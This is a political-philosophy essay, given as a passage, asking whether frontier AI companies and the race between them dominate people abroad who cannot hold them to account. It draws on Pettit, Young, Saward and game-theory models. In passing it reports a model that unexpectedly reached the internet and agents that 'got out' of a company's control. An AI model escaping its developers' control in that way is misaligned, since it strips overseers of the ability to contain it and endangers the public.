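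The companies have a good defence, because they did not create the weaknesses and publishing the methods would have helped thieves. They resemble the space agency that could deflect an asteroid it did not send. But people on the ground would still want that agency to answer to them. The need to keep the methods from thieves also doesn't explain why Britain should get an early warning and Kenya should not.

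Unlike a worldwide catastrophe, this is a danger that people can escape, because the post-quantum standards are public and anyone can adopt them. The difficulty is time. Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them later, once a method for breaking the encryption exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. The data is in danger if

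*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a clinic in Nairobi must keep medical records secret for 20 years and needs four years to switch to new encryption. Its patients are safe only if the old encryption holds for at least 24 years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, which gives them a switching time of about half a year. The clinic knows how long its records must stay secret and how long it needs to switch, but the people who know most about how long the old encryption will hold are presumably at the two companies and the NSA. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but the clinic can't check this because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery.

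The companies are also strengthening safeguards that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such a safeguard is a rule built into a model to benefit everyone who relies on encryption, though it may also block some honest cryptographers. By Steingrüber and Baum's test, the rule doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another model. But attackers can switch models too, so a rule that is easier to escape gives the woman in Nairobi less protection.

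### When a company stops itself

A company can also limit itself by stopping work. Suppose the Californian company pauses the training of its most capable models for eleven days after one of them unexpectedly reaches the internet. Nobody outside the company orders the pause, and the company alone decides when to end it.

The pause would probably be good for people everywhere, but it would give none of them any control over it. Someone in Kenya who thought eleven days was too short could not extend it to twelve. Like any voluntary safety policy, the pause would last only as long as the company wanted, and the company might end it early because rivals were catching up.

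Anderson's idea does apply to such a pause in one way, because the company protects outsiders by governing its employees, who are the ones ordered to stop. Her remedy of giving workers a voice might therefore help outsiders too, if engineers who thought a run was dangerous could object without losing their jobs. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse.

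Still, employees don't represent outsiders. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he did. The staff used their power over the company to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to supervise him. Many also held a stake in the company, so they had a financial reason to want it to grow, which people in Nairobi did not.

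### Does a ruler have to give orders?

Governments normally give orders, punish people who disobey, claim a right to be obeyed and control a territory. An employer does the first three within the workplace, and a platform does them in a weaker form. An AI company does none of these things to the woman in Nairobi. It gives her no orders, and it can't punish her by banning her from its product because she doesn't use it. It claims no right to her obedience, and she lives under Kenyan law on land it doesn't control.

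So the company does not govern her under Anderson's definition. Beckman would agree, because he thinks power without a claim to authority does not make anyone a subject.

But governments give orders because they need people to do things, such as pay taxes or serve on juries. The company needs nothing from the woman in Nairobi, so it has no reason to command her. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay and users can close their accounts, but she has nothing to withhold, which leaves her in a worse bargaining position than the people the company does govern.

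Perhaps decisive control over someone's safety can take the place of orders, then. To test this, suppose only one company makes a drug that some patients need to stay alive, and nobody else could start making it in time. The company gives the patients no orders, yet they will die if it closes the factory. They should be able to challenge a decision to close it before someone independent who can overrule the company. But few people would say that they are entitled to elect the company's directors or vote on the prices of its other products.

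A government can decide a wider range of things than the drug company can. It can pass a law next year on a matter nobody has thought of yet, so its subjects need a continuing say in who decides. The drug company has power over the patients in only one matter, so a check on that decision would be enough. Control over people's safety can therefore be a reason for accountability even when they aren't given orders, but it doesn't by itself support a claim to full membership.

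AI companies' decisions may not be confined to one matter, though. In 2026 alone, they affected the safety of other firms' computers and the secrecy of messages worldwide. If the companies' models also come to screen loans and run hospitals, a separate check on every decision would be hard to manage, and an outsider's claim would look more like a citizen's.

The two events of 2026 also involved different kinds of control. In December the companies knew what they had found and could choose what to do with it. This is the continuing discretion that made solar geoengineering look like rule. In July OpenAI had that discretion only until the agents got out. A catastrophic loss of control would resemble July, so a check would have to apply to the decision to start the run.

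### The state behind the company

The company's lawyers could answer that it governs nobody, because it operates under American law. If anyone rules the woman in Nairobi, it is the state that permits the run. The earlier argument from permission relied on what the law allows, but there is now evidence that the US government also takes part in the decisions. The administration asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. According to VandeHei, it has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and the NSA scrutinises such models more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

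If this is right, the company's power is less arbitrary than it looks from outside, but the company still rules, with the state as a second ruler. Anderson points out that employers govern their workers even though much of their power over them comes from the law. Similarly, when English law put a wife's property under her husband's control, both he and Parliament ruled her.

The state also doesn't seem to be fully in charge. It only asked for a pause, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies complied. Its power to stop a company is of little use to anyone until the company reports what it has found. The companies knew the secret about encryption before the NSA did, and California alleges that OpenAI still hasn't told it about every loss of control.

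Where the state is in charge, what happens to the woman in Nairobi depends on the state's priorities. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on 5 December that the companies must act in the best interest of "the American people and the world". He described the administration's own "North Star" as the safety, security and prosperity of the American people, Caputo and colleagues report. He therefore asks the companies to consider Kenyans, but doesn't include them in the aim he gives for the government.

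Secrecy weakens even the Americans' control. They can vote out an administration for approving a dangerous model or blocking a useful one, but only if they find out that it did. The woman in Nairobi can't vote in American elections, however much she knows about what the administration did.

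## The AI race and domination without a single dominator

The Californian company could also defend itself by pointing to its rivals. It might tell the woman in Nairobi that it would gladly slow down, but the others would carry on and she would be in just as much danger. Each rival could tell her the same. If they are all telling the truth, none of them controls whether she is safe, and it is hard to say who is ruling her.

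### Everyone wants a slower race

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", and he proposed three steps. The first was to give independent evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have, and it was the only step Anthropic committed to taking whatever its rivals did. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

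Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head rival companies, quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

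There is some reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has more to gain from a slower race than one trying to catch up. But the heads of companies that were behind also agreed with the proposal, though only on social media.

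Meanwhile the race sped up. Between August and October METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

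These figures measure speed, and a monopolist might speed up too, so the redactions are better evidence of competitive pressure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may well be sincere, since helping rivals go faster would make the race worse. But competition still gives a company a respectable reason to withhold the evidence outsiders would need in order to object.

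The missing evidence matters because METR and Anthropic don't always agree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold at the time. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report, while someone in Nairobi who wanted to judge who was right could read only the public one.

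### Two developers

A small model shows how developers can all prefer a slower race and still keep racing. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or wait. Coming first is worth 100 points. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, and if only one races, it has a 90% chance. Each developer that races adds a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the same risk used so far, while waiting adds no risk. Each developer loses 10,000 points in a catastrophe, so each one that races lowers both developers' scores by about 10 points on average.

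| | A's points | B's points | Added chance that the woman in Nairobi dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 | none |
| Only A races | 80 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Only B races | 0 | 80 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 | about 1 in 5,000 |

If B waits, A gets 50 points by waiting and 80 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by waiting and 30 by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and end up with 30 points each, though both would have had 50 if they had waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

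In this model, each developer can truthfully say that it would prefer everyone to slow down, but not that it would slow down if the other did, because it would gain 30 points by racing while the other waited. A developer that sincerely offers to slow down if the other does must care about something besides points or expect somebody to enforce the deal.

The woman's danger is the same whether A or B comes first. Suppose Kenyans get a say over A and use it to make A wait. B still races, so her risk falls only by half.

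A say over one developer could be worth even less if the danger comes from the first system to reach some level of ability, whoever builds it, and the race ends there. Stopping A would then only ensure that B builds it, and the woman would be worse off if B is less careful. Amodei similarly argues that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

A rule that binds both developers works much better. Suppose it penalizes racing by 41 points. If the other developer waits, a developer gets 39 points by racing and 50 by waiting. If the other races, it gets −11 by racing and 0 by waiting. Both therefore wait, neither incurs the penalty, and each gets 50 points instead of the 30 it would get if both raced without the rule. Because the developers would gain from such a rule, their calls for regulation are more believable.

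### Two masters or none

Pettit and Lovett think domination always needs a dominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lovett as saying that "to be dominated is to have a master". Landowners who never coordinate don't count as a master, but Lovett does count what he calls *latent teams*, groups that have already solved the problem of coordinating or are just about to. For example, a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because any diner who tries to throw him out can expect help from the other diners and the staff.

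AI developers are not a latent team, at least in the race, since they can't coordinate even on a slowdown that would benefit them all. So on this theory the industry as a whole doesn't dominate the woman in Nairobi. Each developer might still dominate her, and pressure from rivals is a poor defence. A planter who would go bankrupt if he freed his slaves while his neighbours kept theirs is still a master. Similarly, A can start its run or call it off, and what it would lose by calling it off doesn't put anyone else in control of the decision.

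This gives the woman two masters, each of whom owes her a check on its own share of the danger. That seems right if the risks add up, but not if the danger comes from whichever system is first. In that case, neither company can make her safer as long as the other races. If power over her safety means being able to make a difference to it, neither company has any. Yet she is in exactly as much danger as she would be if a single company had decided alone, so the second company can't have freed her just by joining the race.

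Pettit could reply that the power to harm someone doesn't require the power to save her. Suppose two gunmen are aiming at a traveller, and each will fire if the other doesn't. Neither can save the traveller by lowering his gun, but the traveller is plainly at their mercy. This is a good reply, but it makes it harder to distinguish the AI company from a central bank. The company differed from the bank because its power over the woman was decisive, and neither gunman's power is decisive in that sense.

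On a broader idea of power, a developer might have power over the woman even if its rival would have brought about the same catastrophe. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, for example, defends the view that agents can have power that doesn't work only through their intentional actions or consist in causing an outcome. The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to such ideas that people who get what they want without doing anything may simply be lucky rather than powerful. His objection has less force against developers, who are doing a great deal.

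### When the system dominates

Other philosophers think the system itself can dominate people. This idea of structural domination goes back to nineteenth-century critics of capitalism, who argued that a worker could leave any particular boss but had to have some boss, because a few people owned all the land and tools. The woman in Nairobi is in a similar position, since she could be rid of A and still be exposed to B.

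William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as arguing that the market dominated people much as a master does. Producers have to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, and they can challenge the market from inside only by offering something better or cheaper, which strengthens it. Anthropic illustrates this problem. Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded it to build AI carefully and to start what he calls a "race to the top". The company may have made its rivals more careful, but it also added another competitor to the AI race.

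If Marx is right, the developers are victims too. This view has some merit, but the developers entered the race voluntarily and can leave it, as Coxon did by resigning, though leaving costs a great deal of money. People in Nairobi cannot opt out of their exposure to its risks.

Gädeke (2020) argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that domination lies in laws and customs that give some people a lower standing than others. A patriarchal society can therefore dominate a woman even if she has carefully avoided every man who might control her. No one has to organise such a system. In the American South, white people kept segregation going largely by living their ordinary lives as parents, teachers and salesmen.

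The race itself isn't a system of this kind. A and B would have the same incentives if they were the only people on Earth. The legal order around the race looks more like one, because AI companies have to answer to American and European regulators but hardly ever to a Kenyan. This would still be true if a monopoly replaced the race. So on Gädeke's account, the race increases the woman's danger, but she is dominated by a legal order in which she has no standing.

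The American philosopher Iris Marion Young defined domination in a way that fits the race better. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she argued that people live under domination if others can determine the conditions of their actions without reciprocation, either directly or through the structural consequences of what those others do. The developers do this to the woman in Nairobi, who does nothing comparable to them.

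In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young asked who has to put such things right. She imagined Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to become condominiums. Sandy finds a flat she can afford, but she can't pay the deposit because she has spent her savings on a car to get to work. She may end up homeless even though everyone she deals with has followed the rules. Young concluded that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to work together to change it, and that those with more power or privilege should do more. In AI, the people responsible would include investors, chip makers and customers as well as developers and governments.

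But Young's theory suits housing markets, with their thousands of participants, better than it suits AI. Only a few companies lead the race, and their chief executives have publicly called it dangerous. Spreading the responsibility over everyone who has paid for a chatbot would assign them too little of it.

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, also finds the cause in the wider structure, arguing that AI systems in areas such as health care and finance dominate citizens mainly because of gaps in the law. Better explanations of what the systems do are not enough, on this view. A dictator who explains exactly when and why he will interfere with his subjects is still a dictator. Letting evaluators into an AI company may likewise not be enough if nobody can act on what they find. Maas's solution is legislation that gives citizens real power over how companies build and use these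 systems, but the woman in Nairobi can't vote for the legislatures that would have to pass it.

### Gunslingers and a bystander

The developers also endanger each other, since a worldwide catastrophe would harm the staff of both. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt argued in 2018 that equals can dominate one another. For example, two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless place live at each other's mercy, because whoever draws first can kill the other. Schmidt called this *mutual domination* and used it to argue for gun control, since universal gun ownership gives everybody more people to fear even if it makes nobody superior.

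Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees. He accepts that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will, but thinks people object to slavery or patriarchy because it gives them inferior status, and neither gunslinger is inferior to the other. If he is right, A and B don't dominate each other.

That objection doesn't apply to the woman in Nairobi, who is more like an unarmed bystander, no match for either gunslinger and no threat to them. She has a stronger complaint than they do but a much weaker bargaining position, because she has no restraint to offer in return for theirs. The remedy for mutual domination is a law that disarms both sides, or at least a truce. A law would protect the bystander too, but a truce might not, since the gunslingers could agree to stop aiming at each other and keep firing into the air.

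The United States and China have begun to discuss something like a truce. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

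A rule about military decisions deals with what each country fears from the other. It would help Kenyans if it prevented a war, but it wouldn't affect a company's training run. A principle of keeping AI under human control would cover loss of control if the two governments turned it into limits that someone could check.

### Bad luck or injustice?

People made the AI race and could change it. Companies chose to enter it, investors pay for it, and governments allow it. This makes the race different from a drought, though someone who agrees with Pettit and Lovett could say that domination without a dominator is only bad luck of that kind.

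That distinguishes structural domination from bad luck, but it could still be another name for injustice. Sandy is a victim of injustice, and calling the housing market her master doesn't seem to add much. To test whether the idea adds anything, we need a case where the unfair risk is gone but something is still wrong. Suppose insurers raise their premiums enough that every developer waits. The woman in Nairobi is safe for now, and someone who objects only to unfair risks has nothing left to complain about. But the race will start again if premiums fall, and she will have no more say in it than before. A believer in structural domination can explain why she still has a complaint, which is that her safety depends on a price she can't influence.

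So the idea does add something, but it may apply too widely. A coffee farmer's living also depends on a price she can't influence, and if every market dominates everyone in it, the problem of defining domination too broadly returns in a worse form. Gädeke can avoid this by requiring a difference in standing. Those who think incentives alone can dominate people have no such limit, and would need to explain why the AI race is worse than the coffee market. They could point to the stakes and the lack of any exit, but neither shows that anyone is being ruled.

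### Who could end the race

The better reply to the company in California is that people do control the race, even if no single company does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei agrees, at least about the risks. He says the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's legislative proposals include a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors.

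Developers might even manage without a law if they expected to meet again. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly and can see what the other does. Each waits as long as the other has always waited, but if one of them ever races, both race from then on. Let *d* be the chance that another round follows the present one. A developer that always waits can expect 50/(1 − *d*) points in total. One that races now gets 80 points in this round and 30 in each later one, or 80 + 30*d*/(1 − *d*). Waiting is at least as good if

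*d* ≥ 0.6

So restraint can last if there is at least a 60% chance of another round and cheating is easy to see. Evaluators inside the companies would help make cheating visible. METR's findings are a reason to doubt that another round is that likely, because if AI speeds up AI research enough, the winner of one round might pull so far ahead that there is no next round worth waiting for.

Pettit can't simply hold the developers responsible as a group, because he thinks a group that might form is not yet an agent. Developers who might agree on a slowdown therefore don't yet control the race together. But each can be at fault for not trying to form such a group, just as strangers on a beach can be at fault for not organising to rescue a swimmer none of them could save alone.

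Moreover, governments are already agents. The United States and China could each impose the 41-point penalty on their own companies tomorrow, which would end the race within each country but not between them. They may not want to. When the companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, The Times of Israel reported. In an earlier essay, Amodei doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop.

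If nobody acts, a company can say that rival companies left it no choice, and Washington can say the same about Beijing. This excuse is weaker for the two governments together, because they could blame only, perhaps, a few developers in other countries. Responsibility for the remedy therefore falls mainly on the two governments, and on the companies to the extent that they obstruct it.

The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, or 21% of the world's population. Suppose they agree to limit dangerous training runs, enforce the limit, and keep the right to raise it whenever both like. The woman in Nairobi would be much safer than she is during the race. But the two governments, acting together, would now decide how much danger she is in, so Pettit and Lovett could easily identify them as her master.

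## The promise to build AI for the benefit of all humanity

The leading AI companies say they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity, which includes the woman in Nairobi. On the legal reading, she is not subject to the Californian company, partly because it claims no authority over her. But if a company decides which risks humanity should run, and says it does so on humanity's behalf, perhaps it does claim authority over her.

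### What the companies promised

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The mission appears in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, along with the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." (A *fiduciary* must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does when managing money for a child.) In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with similar values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

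OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a business, OpenAI Group. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that both have the same mission. Gioino (2026) reports that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI's tax forms for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form it filed in late 2025 instead uses the mission statement from its Charter, which never contained the word "safely". Dropping the words about financial return matters at least as much, because OpenAI's investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their profits.

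On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models do more in the world, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company writes the Spec and sets firm boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) committed the company to the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this and the other "red-line principles" are unchanged.

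*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It gives the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Askell and colleagues accept that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and call Anthropic's decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet on our part". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for companies that focus on safety to be at the frontier.

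### Who can enforce the promises

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

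This promise seems to cover the woman in Nairobi, but she can't enforce it. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests. In an unlisted company, shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so she would have needed $10 billion of shares to sue on her own. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public, so suing it should soon require a smaller shareholding.

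Anthropic describes its legal form as giving the board "latitude" to weigh the wider harms of a decision, such as whether to deploy an AI system. This allows the directors to protect outsiders but doesn't require them to. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. But Fortune (2026) reports that a supermajority of investors can terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

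OpenAI's promise is somewhat better enforced. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the company restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the change. The group considers the most important concession to be that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security matters. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay.

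Even so, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to oversee the company. The public also does not know whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board, and the Foundation received 26% of the company's shares. The Foundation therefore gains financially when the company it supervises does well.

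Before the restructuring, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* told the attorneys general that OpenAI's beneficiaries were the public, "including the people of California and Delaware". The woman in Nairobi is also a beneficiary, since the mission mentions all of humanity, but the officials who can enforce that mission on her behalf answer to voters in two American states.

### Speaking for people who never asked

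The political theorist Michael Saward uses the term *representative claim* for a claim to speak or act for a group, whether or not the group chose the claimant. One of his examples is the singer Bono, who said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice at all, and added, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Saward thinks such claims are a large part of politics, and that elected politicians make them too.

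In Saward's analysis, a *maker* claims to an *audience* that a *subject* stands for an *object*, which is related to a *referent*. Bono is both the maker and the subject. The object is his picture of Africans as poor and voiceless, and the referent is the actual people, many of whom might not recognise themselves in it. His audience is mostly in rich countries.

OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity isn't by itself a claim to represent it. The Charter's "fiduciary duty" to humanity comes much closer, because a fiduciary acts on someone else's behalf. Taylor likewise writes that the most powerful technology must reflect "the world's collective interests". The object of this claim is a humanity with shared interests, which AGI can serve if the right people build it, but the referent is 8.3 billion people who disagree about whether anybody should build it.

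Some self-appointed representatives do good work, and nobody could hold an election for all of them. In *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012), Laura Montanaro, another political theorist, proposed judging them by whether the people they speak for can authorize them and hold them to account without voting. People might authorize a campaigner by joining her organisation or publicly endorsing her, and hold her to account by leaving or by denying that she speaks for them. Montanaro warns that the people who give a representative power are often not the people it claims to speak for. An aid charity, for example, depends on its donors, so the poor people it speaks for can't hold it to account by withdrawing money.

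AI companies have the same problem. Investors, employees and paying customers give OpenAI its power, and they can take some of it away. The woman in Nairobi has given it no power. Even if she used ChatGPT every day, she would be authorizing the company to answer her questions, not to choose what risks her neighbours run. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, but not whether it should build them. The company's staff approve the final changes to the Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

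In 2016 Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never created the board, and the philosopher Émile Torres, who quotes the remark in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, says Altman was lying. Altman may have meant it and later dropped the plan. An elected board would have given the woman in Nairobi a way to authorize the company and hold it to account, and nothing OpenAI has done since comes close to that.

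The companies also differ from Bono in where their power comes from. If enough Africans told the world that he didn't speak for them, governments might stop listening to him, leaving him with little influence. If everyone in Kenya said the same about OpenAI, the company would still have its computers and could start the run.

### Bed nets and mosquitoes

The promise might nevertheless make the woman a subject on the legal reading. The company chooses which risks humanity will run and says it chooses on humanity's behalf. Someone who chooses on another person's behalf normally has authority over that person's affairs, as a guardian has over a child's. So the company seems to be claiming authority over humanity, as the legal reading requires.

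A counterexample to this argument is a charity whose mission is to free all African children from malaria. It never asked the children or their parents, but it doesn't rule them by handing out bed nets, and any family can refuse a net.

Now suppose the charity releases mosquitoes with an altered gene that should wipe out the species that spread malaria. Its scientists have concluded that the benefit to Africans outweighs the risk to the local ecology. No family can refuse this, so the charity has judged a risk for other people and imposed it on them. But it hasn't claimed that they must accept its judgement, and it might stop if Kenya's government ordered it to. Target Malaria, a research project, had released genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso with official permission. When the government ordered it to end its work there in August 2025, the project suspended the work.

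But if the charity told Kenya's government that it had no right to interfere, because decisions about malaria belonged to the charity that acts for all African children, the charity would be claiming a right to decide for those children.

In their missions, the companies promise a benefit, as the charity does with its bed nets. Anthropic's "calculated bet" resembles the release of the mosquitoes. The company has weighed the danger of building AI against the danger of leaving it to less careful developers, and people who took no part in the bet could die as a result. In these documents, however, the companies don't claim a right to decide for humanity. Altman (2026) even says in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI need to come from "democratic processes" and not only from AI companies.

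The Model Spec claims authority only over the models and the people who use them. It ranks instructions by "levels of authority", and no developer or user can override the company's highest rules.

OpenAI is stricter about what its models may decide than about what it may decide itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". A company that starts a dangerous training run also makes a private decision that affects future society, and nobody in Kenya can correct it.

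OpenAI's use of the word "fiduciary" is the best evidence that it claims authority over people, but a fiduciary doesn't always have authority over those it serves. A guardian can sell a child's house in a way that binds the child, while company directors control the company's property and not the shareholders' lives. When OpenAI starts a training run, the woman in Nairobi has no duty to go along with it. She can campaign against it, and Kenya can try to have it banned, without disobeying anyone.

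The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011), roughly, that a fiduciary relation arises when one party has discretionary power to manage another's interests and the other is vulnerable to that power. If he is right, a company that declares a fiduciary duty to humanity is admitting that it has such power over humanity. That would help the woman's case on the power reading of being ruled, but not on the legal one.

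A defender of the argument could cite Oberdiek's view that imposing a deadly risk is itself a claim to authority. On that view, though, the promise adds nothing to the argument, because a company that cared only about profit would make the same claim by starting the same training run.

The legal reading has a further difficulty here, because on Beckman's version of it a body has authority only if enough people accept its claim to authority, and most people have never heard of OpenAI's Charter. And if the promise did make the woman a subject, OpenAI could end her subjection by deleting a few words from its website, even though she would be in just as much danger afterwards.

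Still, the promise gives her a stronger complaint. A stranger who invests his own money badly can tell her it is none of her business, but not if he has announced that he is investing on her behalf. Similarly, a company that says it acts for humanity can't reasonably refuse to explain itself to people on the grounds that they are outsiders.

### Is humanity a better client than shareholders?

Defenders of the missions can argue that somebody will build AI, and that everyone should prefer a company that tries to benefit humanity to one that works only for its shareholders. Suppose a training run would earn $20 billion in profit and has the usual one in 1,000 chance of killing a tenth of humanity, which comes to 830,000 expected deaths. A company that considers only profit would go ahead, but one that also values each life at just $100,000 would count an expected loss of $83 billion and call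 off the run.

This is a good argument for having such a mission, and for the rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when making safety decisions. But a company with this mission will count everyone's gains as well as their losses. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the company believes that its AI will eventually prevent half of these deaths, and that the run would make this happen ten days sooner. It then expects the run to save 850,000 lives, slightly more than it expects to lose, so it goes ahead after all.

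The decision changed because of two guesses, made by people whose careers and fortunes depend on the run. The woman in Nairobi might guess differently, or weigh the guesses differently.

OpenAI also decides what its promise means. In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, Latsonas (2026) imagines a vegan called Ben who lectures his friends about how eating meat endangers humanity, then orders a steak one evening and explains that he has reconsidered. Altman writes that making society more resilient may sometimes require OpenAI to give people less freedom in how they use AI, and he promises that the company will be open about when and why its principles change. Such changes may well be sensible, but openness only lets the people OpenAI claims to serve find out about them.

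### Tyranny and public buy-in

Torres calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny" because they are building, without the public's permission, a technology they say will be more powerful than any before it. Torres argues that Altman and Amodei promise democracy will flourish once superintelligence arrives, but won't let the public decide whether anyone should build it.

The charge of hypocrisy has some force because the elected board was never created, but the charge of tyranny is harder to support. Gutenberg didn't ask Europe's permission to introduce his printing press, and that didn't make him a tyrant, so acting without permission can't be enough to make someone one. Torres also imagines the head of a Toronto fertilizer company announcing a new compound that might explode and kill everyone in North America. The police would surely arrest him for endangering people rather than for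 ruling them.

Torres believes the public would probably vote to end the development of increasingly powerful AI if it could. The evidence comes largely from the United States, where a Glassdoor survey that Torres cites found that only 43% of employees view AI favourably. Opinion elsewhere is often more favourable. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford University's AI Index reported in 2025, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Neither survey shows how the world would vote, because people can like a chatbot without accepting a risk of extinction. But when Torres writes that "we don't want it", Torres is also claiming to speak for other people, most of whom never authorized this.

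The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". It leaves open whether the public will agree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, were among the first to sign.

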